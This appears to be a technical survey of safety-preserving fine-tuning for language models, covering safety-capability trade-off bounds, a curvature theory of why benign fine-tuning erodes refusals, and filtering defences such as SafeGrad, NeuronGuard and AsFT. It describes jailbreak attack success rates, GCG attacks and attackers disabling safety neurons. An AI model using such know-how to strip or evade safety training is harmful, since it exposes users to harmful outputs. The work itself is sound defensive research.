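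Sener and Koltun (2018) point out in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* that a stationary model may not be on the frontier. There could be no small step that improves both scores, even though a distant set of weights would be better on both. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* that stationarity guarantees optimality only under conditions such as convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, with no separate local dips), which neural networks do not generally satisfy. Training in small steps can therefore stop improving both scores before the model reaches the frontier.

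Whether an update can improve safety also depends on how safety is scored. The main version of *SafeGrad* scores safety by how closely the fine-tuned model reproduces the original model's output probabilities on a set of safety prompts. The original model gets a perfect score by definition, so no update can score higher. Training on this score aims to preserve safety, and any improvement over the original model's attack success rate (ASR) would be a side effect.

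### Why the original model may have room to improve

The original model has not been trained on the new task, and its safety training covers only some kinds of harmful requests, so new jailbreaks expose gaps. The model can therefore be far from the frontier for a particular task and safety test.

The four original models in the ASCENT experiments of Qi and colleagues had a lot of room to improve in both safety and usefulness. They complied with 24% to 39.5% of the jailbreak prompts and had ROUGE-L scores of 26.5% to 31.9% for dialogue summaries. Plain fine-tuning raised the ROUGE-L scores to 45.0% and 46.3% for the two models with reported results. Some of that gain was probably easy to achieve, because ROUGE-L scores rise when a model matches the length and wording of the reference summaries. Other tasks left less room for improvement. Qwen3-30B already answered 94% of the science questions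 correctly, so it could gain at most six percentage points.

In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers, to improve the general helpfulness and harmlessness of Mistral-7B. Their method, GAPO, rescales the gradients for the two goals and combines them into one update direction meant to improve both. They compared GAPO with training on either goal alone. Higher scores are better.

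| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Both (GAPO) | 7.48 | 7.92 |

GAPO raised both scores well above the starting point. But training on one goal alone raised that goal's score further and ruined the other, so GAPO didn't remove the tension between them. To save memory, Li and colleagues used only the last layer's gradients to calculate how to combine the goals, so the mathematical guarantee doesn't strictly cover the whole update.

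The ASCENT results have the same pattern. Qi and colleagues varied the number of training steps between the method's safety corrections. The table gives averages over the four models on dialogue summaries.

| Model | ROUGE-L | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.3% | 31.5% |
| Correction every 4 steps | 43.1% | 8.3% |
| Correction every 16 steps | 45.4% | 11.1% |
| Correction every 24 steps | 45.5% | 15.8% |

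Every setting beats the original model on both measures, but a developer choosing between settings still has to give up some safety to get better summaries. This trade-off gets worse with more steps. Going from 4 steps to 16 raises ROUGE-L by 2.3 points and ASR by 2.8, while going from 16 to 24 raises ROUGE-L by only 0.1 points and ASR by 4.7.

These settings show the limits of only one method, and other methods may achieve better combinations of safety and usefulness. For example, *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) reports better combinations of safety and general utility from training only selected parts of the model than from applying gradient surgery to the whole model.

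### Bounds on what fine-tuning can lose

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, approach the problem from the other side, by bounding how far a model can fall short on safety and on the task. They define the safety gap as

$$G_s(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_s,\ y \sim \mu_s(x)}\big[\log \mu_s(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x;\ \theta)\big]$$

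Here $\mathcal{D}_s$ is the distribution of prompts in the original safety training and $\mu_s(x)$ is the distribution of target answers to prompt $x$. The gap is zero when the model gives every answer its target probability, and it grows as the model's probabilities diverge from the target ones. The capability gap $G_f$ is the same quantity for the task's prompts $\mathcal{D}_f$ and answers $\mu_f$. The paper then analyses two strategies for safer fine-tuning.

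**Adding safety data.** The developer minimises the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the loss on a set of safety examples. These examples come from a substitute for the original safety data, with prompts $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ and answers $\hat\mu$. Chen and colleagues assume that the model can represent all the target answers exactly. Their proof also needs log-probabilities of limited size, so that no answer's probability gets arbitrarily close to zero. The safety gap is then at most a sum of terms that depend on three things:

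- the weight on safety, through a term proportional to $1/\lambda$
- the mismatch between the substitute prompts and the original ones
- the mismatch between the substitute answers and the original ones

The capability gap satisfies

$$G_f(\theta) \le \lambda \sum_{x\ \text{in both sets}} \hat{\mathcal{D}}(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

The sum covers only prompts that occur in both the safety data and the task data, which Chen and colleagues call *context overlap*. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of answers differ and is zero if they are identical. Suppose 2% of the safety prompts also occur in the task data, and each has a divergence of 3. The bound is then 0.06 when $\lambda = 1$ and 0.3 when $\lambda = 5$. Putting more weight on safety tightens the safety bound but loosens the capability bound.

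**Staying close to the original weights.** The developer trains only on the task but keeps the weights within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original weights $\theta_s$. Suppose that within this radius the safety loss changes by at most $L_s$ per unit of distance. Let $g$ be the gradient of the task loss at $\theta_s$, and let $L_f$ limit how sharply that loss curves. The bounds are

$$G_s(\theta) \le G_s(\theta_s) + L_s\,\varepsilon, \qquad G_f(\theta) \le G_f(\theta_s) - \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{2L_f}$$

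Safety is easier to preserve where the loss landscape is flat around the original model, and the guaranteed gain on the task is larger where the task loss is steep and curves little. The capability bound also requires the radius $\varepsilon$ to be at least $\lVert g\rVert / L_f$, the length of the step used in its proof. Without this condition, the formula would give a gain even at $\varepsilon = 0$, where the model can't change. For a smaller radius, the same proof guarantees a gain of only $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert - L_f\varepsilon^2/2$.

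### Do the experiments support the bounds?

Chen and colleagues trained the Llama-2-7B base model on Orca, a set of general instructions with answers by GPT-4, and treated this as the original safety training. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on other data and measured both gaps from the loss on training examples.

The substitute safety data was either Orca itself or one of two versions of Alpaca with answers from different models. Orca gave the smallest safety gap, followed by the Alpaca version with GPT-4 answers, and the version with answers from an older OpenAI model gave the largest. The two Alpaca versions make a clean comparison because only their answers differ, and the result fits the prediction about mismatched answers.

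When they varied the task instead, code editing had the smallest capability gap. They attribute this to its small overlap with Orca's general text, but this evidence is weaker because code also differs from general text in many other ways. Keeping the weights close to the original model's preserved its behaviour well but limited task learning more than adding safety data did.

The main weakness is that Orca is a general instruction dataset, and none of these experiments measured refusals or harmful replies. They show how well a model retains earlier training, but that finding may or may not carry over to safety.

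Two other studies measured harmful replies directly. Chen and colleagues cite SafeLoRA as an example of staying close to the original weights, which is the more restrictive strategy. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that SafeLoRA made two Llama models safer but consistently less accurate, as one would expect from that strategy. But it made a Qwen model trained on science questions both less safe and less accurate.

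Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned their 7B models on Alpaca with added safety examples equal to 3% of the task data. The model whose original safety data most resembled the task gave unsafe replies 27.7% of the time, compared with 17.3% for the model whose data resembled it least. This gap of about ten points was twice the gap without the added examples. Similarity seems to matter for safety here, but the models' general usefulness scores barely differed (6.79 and 6.68). These results are only indirect evidence about the capability bound, which concerns overlap between the task and the *added* safety data.

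### What the bounds leave open

Chen and colleagues describe their results as fundamental limits, but all four are upper bounds on how large the gaps can be. To prove that a trade-off is unavoidable, they would need a lower bound showing that any model with a small capability gap must have a safety gap of at least some size. Their theorems don't rule out a model that is both safer and more capable than the original.

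In one important case, the bounds imply that there need be no trade-off. If the safety data and the task data share no prompts, the capability bound is zero for every $\lambda$. If the developer also has the original safety data, the safety bound falls towards zero as $\lambda$ grows. The proof assumes that a single model can give the task answers to task prompts and the safety answers to all others. This comes close to assuming that the problem doesn't exist, because in practice training on one prompt changes the answers to others.

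The formal definition of overlap is also very narrow. It counts two prompts that differ by one word as different, whereas in the experiments "overlap" means something closer to having a similar subject. News stories and requests for malware have no prompts in common, yet plain fine-tuning on AG News made Llama-3.1-8B much less safe. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because plain fine-tuning sets $\lambda$ to zero, and the safety bound then places no limit on the loss. But a developer who adds no safety data can't rely on zero overlap to keep a model safe.

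The trade-off curves in the experiments can't show whether the original model could have improved on both safety and the task. A model that truly minimises the task loss plus a positive multiple of the safety loss is always on the Pareto frontier for those two losses, since any model that was better on one and no worse on the other would have a lower total. Varying $\lambda$ therefore moves along the frontier, where reducing one loss increases the other. The experiments also measure the safety gap relative to the model just trained on Orca, so that model's gap starts at about zero and has almost no room to improve.

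*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can improve reasoning while maintaining or improving safety, and argues that the trade-off between safety and capability is therefore not inevitable.

A trade-off is unavoidable when the safety data and the task data require different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the safety data require a refusal and the task data require instructions. The probabilities of the two answers can't add up to more than 1, so a model that refuses 90% of the time can give the instructions at most 10% of the time, whatever its size or training method. Harmless task data should rarely create this conflict, but task data that pair harmful requests with compliant answers can.

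## How curvature can undo a first-order safeguard

Curvature could explain why fine-tuning on harmless data often damages safety, even though *SafeGrad* found the task and safety gradients almost perpendicular. The task gradient changes as the weights move, so training that starts perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety can later turn towards them.

Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) give conditions under which this happens and derive a law by which safety loss grows with the fourth power of training time. A longer version from February 2026, by an overlapping team, contains the proofs and reports experiments on two small models.

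### Fisher information as a measure of sensitivity

The theory needs a measure of how much the model's answers change when its weights change. It uses the Fisher information matrix, here calculated at the original weights $\theta_0$:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log p(y \mid x;\theta_0)\ \nabla \log p(y \mid x;\theta_0)^\top\big]$$

The average is over safety prompts $x$ and the model's own answers $y$. For a small update, $F$ gives the KL divergence between the old and new answers:

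$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

Each eigenvector of $F$ is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue measures how sensitive the model's answers are to moves in that direction. Moving the weights by 0.1 along a direction with eigenvalue 100 changes the answers by 0.5, while the same move along one with eigenvalue 0.01 changes them by only 0.00005.

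The theory then assumes that the original model already gives ideal answers to the safety prompts, so any change makes them worse, and the formula gives the loss of safety. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues define a region of safe updates as those that keep the same quadratic below a chosen limit.

If a few directions account for nearly all the sensitivity, a random update should be harmless. On average, it puts a share $d/n$ of its squared length into any given $d$ of the model's $n$ dimensions. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 3 billion weights, that is about one part in three million. But task updates aren't random, and the theory describes how they can end up in the sensitive directions.

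### The Alignment Instability Condition

Let $P$ be the projection onto the $d$ most sensitive directions. Let $g$ be the gradient of the task loss at the original weights, and $H$ the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, which describes how $g$ changes as the weights move. The *Alignment Instability Condition* has three parts:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The $d$ largest eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the others add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
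2. **Initial orthogonality.** The task gradient starts almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions: $\lVert P g\rVert \le \varepsilon$.
3. **Curvature coupling.** As training follows the gradient, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions: $\lVert F^{1/2} P H g\rVert \ge \gamma$, where $\gamma > 0$.

The product $Hg$ is the rate at which the gradient $g$ changes as the weights move along $g$. The factor $F^{1/2}$ emphasizes changes in the more sensitive directions.

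### Why the loss grows with the fourth power

The proof treats training as a smooth path on which the weights always move against the task gradient. To second order in the training time $t$, the path is

$$\theta(t) - \theta_0 = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3)$$

Initial orthogonality makes the first term nearly vanish in the sensitive directions, so the drift there comes mostly from the second term and grows as $t^2$. The loss of safety grows as the square of the drift:

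$$\text{safety loss} \gtrsim \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}$$

Doubling the training time early in a run therefore multiplies the drift by 4 and the bound on the loss by 16.

Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, which both start at zero. The task loss is $-a - ab$ and the safety loss is $50b^2$. At the start, changing $b$ doesn't affect the task loss, so training on the task only increases $a$. Once $a$ is positive, increasing $b$ also reduces the task loss. After training for time $t$, to leading order, $a = t$ and $b = t^2/2$.

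| Training time $t$ | Drift in $b$ | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

A developer who compared the two gradients only at the start would find no conflict at all.

### How far the theorem reaches

The fourth-power law describes only a limited stretch of training. If the task gradient initially overlaps even slightly with the sensitive directions, the drift also has a term proportional to $t$, which is larger at first. The curvature term overtakes it only once $t$ passes roughly $2\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity-weighted overlap. Later in training, the third-order terms that the expansion leaves out become important. The law therefore can't predict how unsafe a model will be after thousands of steps, especially since fine-tuning in practice takes finite, noisy steps, usually with an optimiser that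 rescales the gradient.

The proof also has a gap. The quadratic formula for the safety loss has a third-order error in the size of the update, which is proportional to $t$. The proof therefore subtracts a term of order $t^3$ from one of order $t^4$, and for small $t$ the subtracted term can be larger. The fourth power still holds in the ideal case where a first small step leaves every answer's probability unchanged to first order, because the probabilities then change by order $t^2$ and the KL divergence by order $t^4$. But part of the change in probabilities comes from the curvature of the answers' own log-probabilities, which could partly cancel the coupling term. The fourth power is therefore a reasonable prediction for this case, but the guaranteed minimum of $\gamma^2 t^4/8$ needs a further assumption.

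The theorem describes training in which the task update is not filtered. It shows that finding no conflict at the start doesn't guarantee safety later, but it doesn't show that a filter applied at every step must fail. In the two-weight example, a filter that always removes the $b$ part of the step keeps the safety loss at zero, and the task still improves through $a$.

A fixed filter can fail if the sensitive directions change during training, as the February paper argues they do. Its appendix lets $F$ vary at a limited rate, which changes the lower bound on drift from $\gamma t^2/2$ to $(\gamma/2 - \rho)t^2$, where $\rho$ reflects how fast the directions turn. This bound is useful only if $\gamma$ exceeds $2\rho$. The extension shows that some rotation need not prevent the drift, but it doesn't prove that rotation defeats a fixed filter.

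The February paper acknowledges that a projection could keep working if it continuously tracked the moving directions. How often it would need updating depends on how fast the directions move. Qi and colleagues found that the main safety directions still had a similarity above 0.8 after 16 training steps in all their settings.

### The assumption that safety can't improve

If the original model's answers to safety prompts are ideal, its safety score is already at a maximum, so the safety gradient is zero. This is the *stationarity assumption*. Under it, no update can improve safety and helpfulness together, because a method can at best preserve the model's original safety.

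The paper's appendix contains a weaker assumption, that the safety loss from any small update is at least the Fisher quadratic minus a third-order error. This assumption still implies that the safety gradient is zero. If the gradient were non-zero, a small enough step along it would improve safety in proportion to the step's length, which is more than the third-order error allows.

Real models often have room to improve. The original models in the ASCENT experiments complied with many of the jailbreak prompts, so their answers were probably not ideal. When the safety gradient is not zero, the early change in safety is proportional to $t$, so a conflict with the task lowers safety much sooner than under the fourth-power law. Curvature matters most when the task and safety gradients are nearly perpendicular, and even then it can help. If the safety score in the two-weight example also had a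 slope of 0.5 in $b$, so that it changed by $0.5b - 50b^2$, the same drift would raise safety by 0.00125 at $t = 0.1$ but leave it 0.01 below its starting value at $t = 0.2$.

Stationarity (a zero safety gradient) is more plausible when the aim is to preserve behaviour. It holds exactly when the score measures closeness to the original model's answers, as in the main version of *SafeGrad*. The Fisher quadratic then correctly measures how much the answers change, but not whether they become safer or less safe.

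### Experiments on two small models

The February paper tests whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, and whether updates along those directions do more harm. The team calculated Fisher matrices from 100 safe answers in the BeaverTails safety dataset. They treated each weight matrix separately and used random projections to compress its gradients to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues fell steeply in every type of weight matrix, which fits the first part of the condition.

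Some of this steepness is automatic, because a matrix built from 100 examples can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. The sharp fall among the largest eigenvalues is better evidence. Guo and colleagues included a control that the February experiment lacks. They compared safety with science questions and found that sensitivity was more concentrated for safety. Both groups used prepared answers instead of samples from the model, so their matrices only approximate the Fisher information in the theory.

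The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, both with LoRA and by training all the weights. Three of the datasets were ordinary tasks. Three more had no openly harmful requests but were chosen because they might damage safety: the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues' method selected, 100 examples of risky financial advice, and 100 of bad medical advice. The last had 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash graded the models' replies to 520 harmful prompts on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful.

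| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Llama, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics, random 100 | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
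| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Two of these results contradict the claim that damage from fine-tuning is unavoidable, though the paper takes the results as confirming it. With LoRA, Llama's grade was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after training on either summaries or mathematics. The boundary between harmless and risky data is also unclear, because random mathematics problems did more damage to Qwen under LoRA than the selected Alpaca examples did.

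### The overlap score

To predict the damage from the weights alone, the team defined an *overlap score* for each weight matrix. It applies the Fisher quadratic to the total task update $\Delta W$, after a random projection $R$ to 4,096 dimensions:

$$\mathrm{OS} = \big(R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)\big)^\top F\,\big(R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{vec}$ flattens the matrix into one long list. Apart from the compression, the score is twice the predicted safety loss. In the two-weight example, an update of $(0.4, 0.08)$ scores 0.64, while $(0.4, 0)$ scores zero.

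When the team trained all the weights, the score broadly tracked harm. The bad-advice datasets scored about as high as the openly harmful data, and the ordinary tasks scored much lower. The exception was the selected Alpaca set. It raised Llama's grade to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random Alpaca examples, but its scores didn't clearly stand out from those of the ordinary tasks. This is a serious miss because a developer most needs a warning about data that look harmless.

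Under LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harm. The paper suggests that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which would make a Fisher matrix from the original model less relevant. It also suggests that the score leaves out curvature coupling. The second explanation is less convincing because $\Delta W$ is the total update and already includes any drift that curvature caused. The score could still fail if the sensitive directions changed or the update was too large for a quadratic approximation.

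A developer can calculate the score before running any safety tests, but only after fine-tuning, because the calculation requires the finished update. A run that moved in the sensitive directions from the first step could also get the same score as one that curved towards them later. The experiments therefore support the idea that movement in sensitive directions is harmful, but they don't test initial orthogonality, curvature coupling or the fourth-power law.

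The team considered the coupling term too expensive to compute. The full matrix $H$ certainly is, but the theory needs only the product $Hg$, which two gradients can approximate:

$$Hg \approx \frac{g(\theta_0 + hg) - g(\theta_0)}{h}$$

for a small number $h$. Noise and rounding could make this estimate poor for a large model, but the cost alone doesn't rule out a test. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, already use an approximation to the curvature of a retained-data loss when they repair models fine-tuned with LoRA.

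### Evidence since February 2026

The February paper describes the damage as inevitable under its conditions and as an intrinsic property of gradient descent. The June abstract by Turbal and colleagues makes a more cautious claim. It gives sufficient conditions under which a static first-order safeguard can fail, but does not establish how often real fine-tuning runs meet them.

Some later measurements cast doubt on initial orthogonality. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) compares changes in a model's internal activations during fine-tuning with a direction that points back towards its behaviour before safety training. The cosine between them was already 0.43 after the first update and reached 0.65 by step 20. Blocking movement along this direction cut harmful replies from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss in task performance. The direction comes from activations,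 though, so it isn't the same as the sensitive weight directions in the theory.

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues offer a first-order alternative. For models trained with a squared-error loss, they prove a lower bound on how much local fine-tuning changes unrelated behaviour. The bound depends on how much the directions that affect the fine-tuned behaviour overlap with those that affect the unrelated behaviour. This spillover can occur even if the training path does not curve.

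The evidence on whether the sensitive geometry changes is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training lowered the largest Fisher eigenvalues by about two orders of magnitude in most layers, and that harmless fine-tuning then raised them again near the output. They measured the drop on examples from the same safety training set, and a model that has learned those refusals well will have small gradients on them, however sensitive it is on new prompts. The drop is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the view that safety is a sharp, brittle structure.

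Bach and colleagues instead found that the geometry of the loss on harmful text was stable. They varied the weights of a Llama 3 8B model along two directions and compared the curvature of the loss before and after fine-tuning. The pattern of curvature changed by only 1.46% for harmful text, compared with 20.37% for general text. But their measure is based on a correlation, so it would miss a uniform increase in curvature, and two directions are a very small sample. Their loss also measures how well the model predicts harmful text, which is weak evidence of whether it will refuse.

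*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) comes closest to testing the growth law, because it tracks Qwen3-8B throughout fine-tuning on 5,000 Dolly examples. Early in training, the weights' movement along a danger direction rose quickly from 0 to 6.0, while the safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. A delayed drop in safety would fit a loss that grows with the square of the drift, but the rapid early drift looks more like first-order overlap than a gradual turn caused by curvature. A direct test would measure the safety loss at several early points and estimate the power of $t$ at which it grows. That power would be about 1 if the task conflicts with a non-zero safety gradient, 2 if safety is stationary but the task overlaps with sensitive directions from the start, and 4 if curvature causes the drift.

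## Filtering task updates during training

A filter checks each training step and removes the part that would make the model less safe. It can catch conflicts that develop during training, but only if it correctly identifies which update directions matter for safety. Some filters calculate a new safety gradient at every step, while others protect a fixed set of directions chosen before training.

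### Gradient surgery

The method in *SafeGrad*, from August 2025, calculates two gradients at each step: $g_T$ from a batch of task examples and $g_S$ from a batch of safety examples. If their inner product is negative, it removes the opposing part of the task gradient, as in the earlier example of two gradients at 120°. It then adds a weighted safety gradient, with $\rho = 1$ by default:

$$g = g_T - \frac{\min(\langle g_T, g_S\rangle,\ 0)}{\lVert g_S\rVert^2}\, g_S + \rho\, g_S$$

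The middle term is zero when the gradients don't conflict.

The developer needs a small set of safety prompts and, for the main version, a frozen copy of the original model. In that version, the safety loss is the KL divergence from the original model's answers, so its gradient is zero at the first step. The filter therefore has no effect until the model has drifted, after which it blocks further drift and pulls the model back.

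The experiments fine-tuned three models with LoRA on 1,000 examples, of which 5% to 25% paired harmful requests with compliant answers. The tasks were SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive), AG News and GSM8K. The table gives averages over five proportions of harmful data. The attack success rate (ASR) was measured on 1,000 harmful prompts.

| Model and task | ASR, plain | ASR, SafeGrad | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, SafeGrad |
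|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, SST-2 | 49.4% | 4.0% | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B, AG News | 42.0% | 3.9% | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, GSM8K | 33.2% | 3.8% | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 53.1% | 2.9% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST-2 | 45.5% | 5.8% | 95.3% | 95.0% |

Fine-tuning with SafeGrad reduced safety far less than plain fine-tuning did, with almost no loss of accuracy. The results include no scores for the original models, so they show only that SafeGrad meets the weakest of the three standards. Every training set contained some harmful examples, so the results don't show how SafeGrad performs on entirely harmless data.

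It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the surgery. With 5% harmful data, a simpler method called SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the task data, did as well as SafeGrad on SST-2 (an ASR of 3.1% against SafeGrad's 3.3%). With 25% harmful data, SafeInstr's ASR was 37.5% and SafeGrad's was 4.2%. But SafeGrad also uses its safety examples more heavily. Both methods had 100 of them, but SafeGrad drew a batch of them at every step, while they made up about a tenth of SafeInstr's training data.

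According to the formula, the projection should matter more when the task gradient is longer relative to the KL gradient. Suppose $\rho = 1$ and the cosine between the two gradients is −0.05, the value measured with 25% harmful data. If the gradients have the same length, simply adding them gives 95% of the predicted safety gain from SafeGrad's step. If the task gradient is 20 times as long as the KL gradient, adding them gives no predicted safety gain, while SafeGrad still gives the full amount. The second case may be common because the KL gradient is small while the model stays close to the original.

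The experiments also used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step separately for each weight. This rescaling can undo a projection. For example, if the safety gradient is $(1, -2)$ and the filtered task gradient is $(2, 1)$, their inner product is zero. But AdamW's first step moves both weights by about the same amount, in proportion to $(1, 1)$, and the inner product of $(1, 1)$ with the safety gradient is −1.

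### Which gradient to correct

SafeGrad always corrects the task gradient, which gives safety priority. When the gradients conflict, *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) picks one of the two at random, removes the part that opposes the other, and adds the results. In the two-weight example with a cosine of −0.5, correcting the task gradient gives predicted gains of 0.25 in utility and 1 in safety, and correcting the safety gradient swaps these gains. Over many steps, both gains average 0.625, compared with 0.5 for simply adding the gradients.

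This doesn't guarantee that every step helps both goals. If the two gradients have equal length and the cosine between them is below about −0.62, the goal whose gradient is corrected gets worse. The cosines SafeGrad measured are far above this threshold.

NeuronGuard is mainly designed to make safety harder to remove. Every 200 steps, it fits a simple classifier in each layer to find the 5% of neurons that best distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. It then trains the model to refuse harmful prompts both normally and with those neurons switched off, so that other neurons learn to support refusal too.

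Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B on 2,000 examples from each of four tasks. After training on SST-2, an undefended Llama complied with 35% of harmful prompts under GCG, a jailbreak that appends an optimised string of characters, and with 89% when an attacker disabled its safety neurons. NeuronGuard cut these rates to 1% and 4%. Accuracy fell by one to seven points across the models and tasks, most for Qwen on GSM8K (65% to 58%). As with SafeGrad, the comparison is with undefended fine-tuning, so it supports only the first standard.

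The safety loss rewards refusing harmful prompts but doesn't penalize refusing harmless ones, so the near-zero ASRs could partly reflect a greater tendency to refuse in general. The ablation tests compare random correction with no correction and with correcting both gradients, but not with SafeGrad's rule, so it is unclear whether the random choice improves on that rule.

A developer can also give priority to usefulness by filtering the updates from safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) removes from each safety gradient the part that lies in directions important for general ability. It estimates those directions from small general-purpose datasets and refreshes them periodically. *Mitigating Fine-tuning Risks in LLMs via Safety-Aware Probing Optimization* instead adds a probe to the gradient calculation to detect directions that could reduce safety. It reports less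 harmful behaviour than plain fine-tuning, with comparable task performance.

### Protecting a low-rank safety subspace

A single safety gradient from a small batch is noisy and covers only the prompts in that batch. SPF, the safety-preserving fine-tuning method of Zhang and colleagues, instead removes the components of each task gradient that conflict with a low-rank safety subspace, whose main direction they estimate from one example. SPF recovers nearly all the original safety, which meets the first standard and comes close to the second. They report that it still does so with adversarial training data or long training.

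They also prove that training with SPF converges on the task and that the drift in safety is bounded. The standard argument for a bound like this shows what it has to assume. Let $d$ be the filtered direction, $\eta$ the step size, and $\varepsilon$ the length of the part of the safety gradient that lies *outside* the protected subspace. If $d$ doesn't oppose the part inside, and the safety score curves by at most $L$, then one step gives

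$$S(\theta + \eta d) \ge S(\theta) - \eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert d\rVert - \tfrac{L}{2}\,\eta^2\lVert d\rVert^2$$

Suppose training takes 1,000 steps of length 0.001, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $L = 10$. The safety score can then fall by at most $0.1 + 0.005 = 0.105$. If the safety directions turn during training and $\varepsilon$ rises to 0.5, the limit becomes 0.505. The bound therefore depends on how well the subspace captures the safety directions, and it is loose for long runs because the drops allowed at each step add up.

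The part of the gradient outside the subspace may be larger than the low-rank findings suggest. In the four models measured earlier, the top 20 singular values left out 5% to 14% of the gradient's squared size. The omitted part therefore has 22% to 37% of the gradient's length, and the bound depends on length. Estimating the subspace from one example adds further error.

A filtered run stops making progress when the filtered gradient reaches zero, even if the full task gradient is still large. The conclusion that the model learns the task as well as it would without a filter therefore also depends on the assumption that the task gradient never lies mostly in the directions the filter removes. The evidence that useful and harmful training share directions makes this assumption less safe, although the filter removes only a few dozen directions per matrix and leaves many others for learning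 the task.

### The narrow safety basin

*AsFT* needs no safety examples. It uses the difference between the weights of the safety-trained model and those of its base model, $d = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$, and treats this as the direction of safety training. During fine-tuning it penalises movement perpendicular to $d$:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert (I - \Pi)\,\Delta W\rVert_2, \qquad \Pi = d\,(d^\top d)^{-1} d^\top$$

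Unlike a projection, this penalty discourages the perpendicular part without forbidding it.

The filtering is based on the idea that a safe model sits in a *narrow safety basin*, a region of weights that extends far along $d$ but only a short way in harmful directions. Before safety collapsed, the weights of Llama-2, Qwen-2 and Gemma-2 could move 13 to 67 times as far along $d$ as along a direction learned from harmful data.

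Something more specific than being perpendicular to $d$ must make the harmful direction dangerous. Its cosine with $d$ was about 0.0006, which the paper presents as evidence that harm lies at right angles to safety training. But random directions had a cosine of about 0.0085, so more than 99.99% of their squared length is also perpendicular to $d$. Earlier research on safety basins found that models stay safe when their weights move a moderate distance in random directions.

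If $d$ is a single direction in the penalty, as it is in those cosines, the penalty applies to almost the whole task update. AsFT would then work mostly by keeping the weights close to their original values. This would also explain why penalising movement *along* $d$ did nothing for safety in one of the paper's own checks, since a penalty on a tiny part of the update should have little effect of any kind.

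The method works well in the reported tests. With 10% harmful examples in the training data, it cut the average ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat over four tasks from 35.5% to 6.9% and raised average utility from 63.1% to 65.6%. Results for other models on AG News varied more. For Qwen-2-7B, the ASR fell from 49.2% to 5.2%, but accuracy also fell, from 90.3% to 87.9%. Llama-3-8B still complied with 15.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 73.6% after plain fine-tuning.

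AsFT can't be used as designed if a company releases only the safety-trained model. A variant for this case learns the harmful direction from harmful data and penalises movement along it. It reduced the average ASR on AG News from 14.8% to 9.0%, while the standard version reached 3.2%.

### Shielding harmful prompts from the update

Another group of methods works with what happens inside each layer when the model reads harmful prompts. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, add a fixed safety module to LoRA, which they calculate from safety data before training. The module projects the adapter's output away from the features that the original model uses for safety. If the columns of $U$ span those features, the update has the form

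$$\Delta W = (I - UU^\top)\,BA$$

Training can change $A$ and $B$ freely, but the layer's output can't change along $U$. *SaLoRA* also starts $A$ and $B$ from values chosen for the task. In a reproduction by the developers of GuardSpace, a later method, SaLoRA did worse than every other defence they tested, though a reproduction in a different setting may understate a method's performance.

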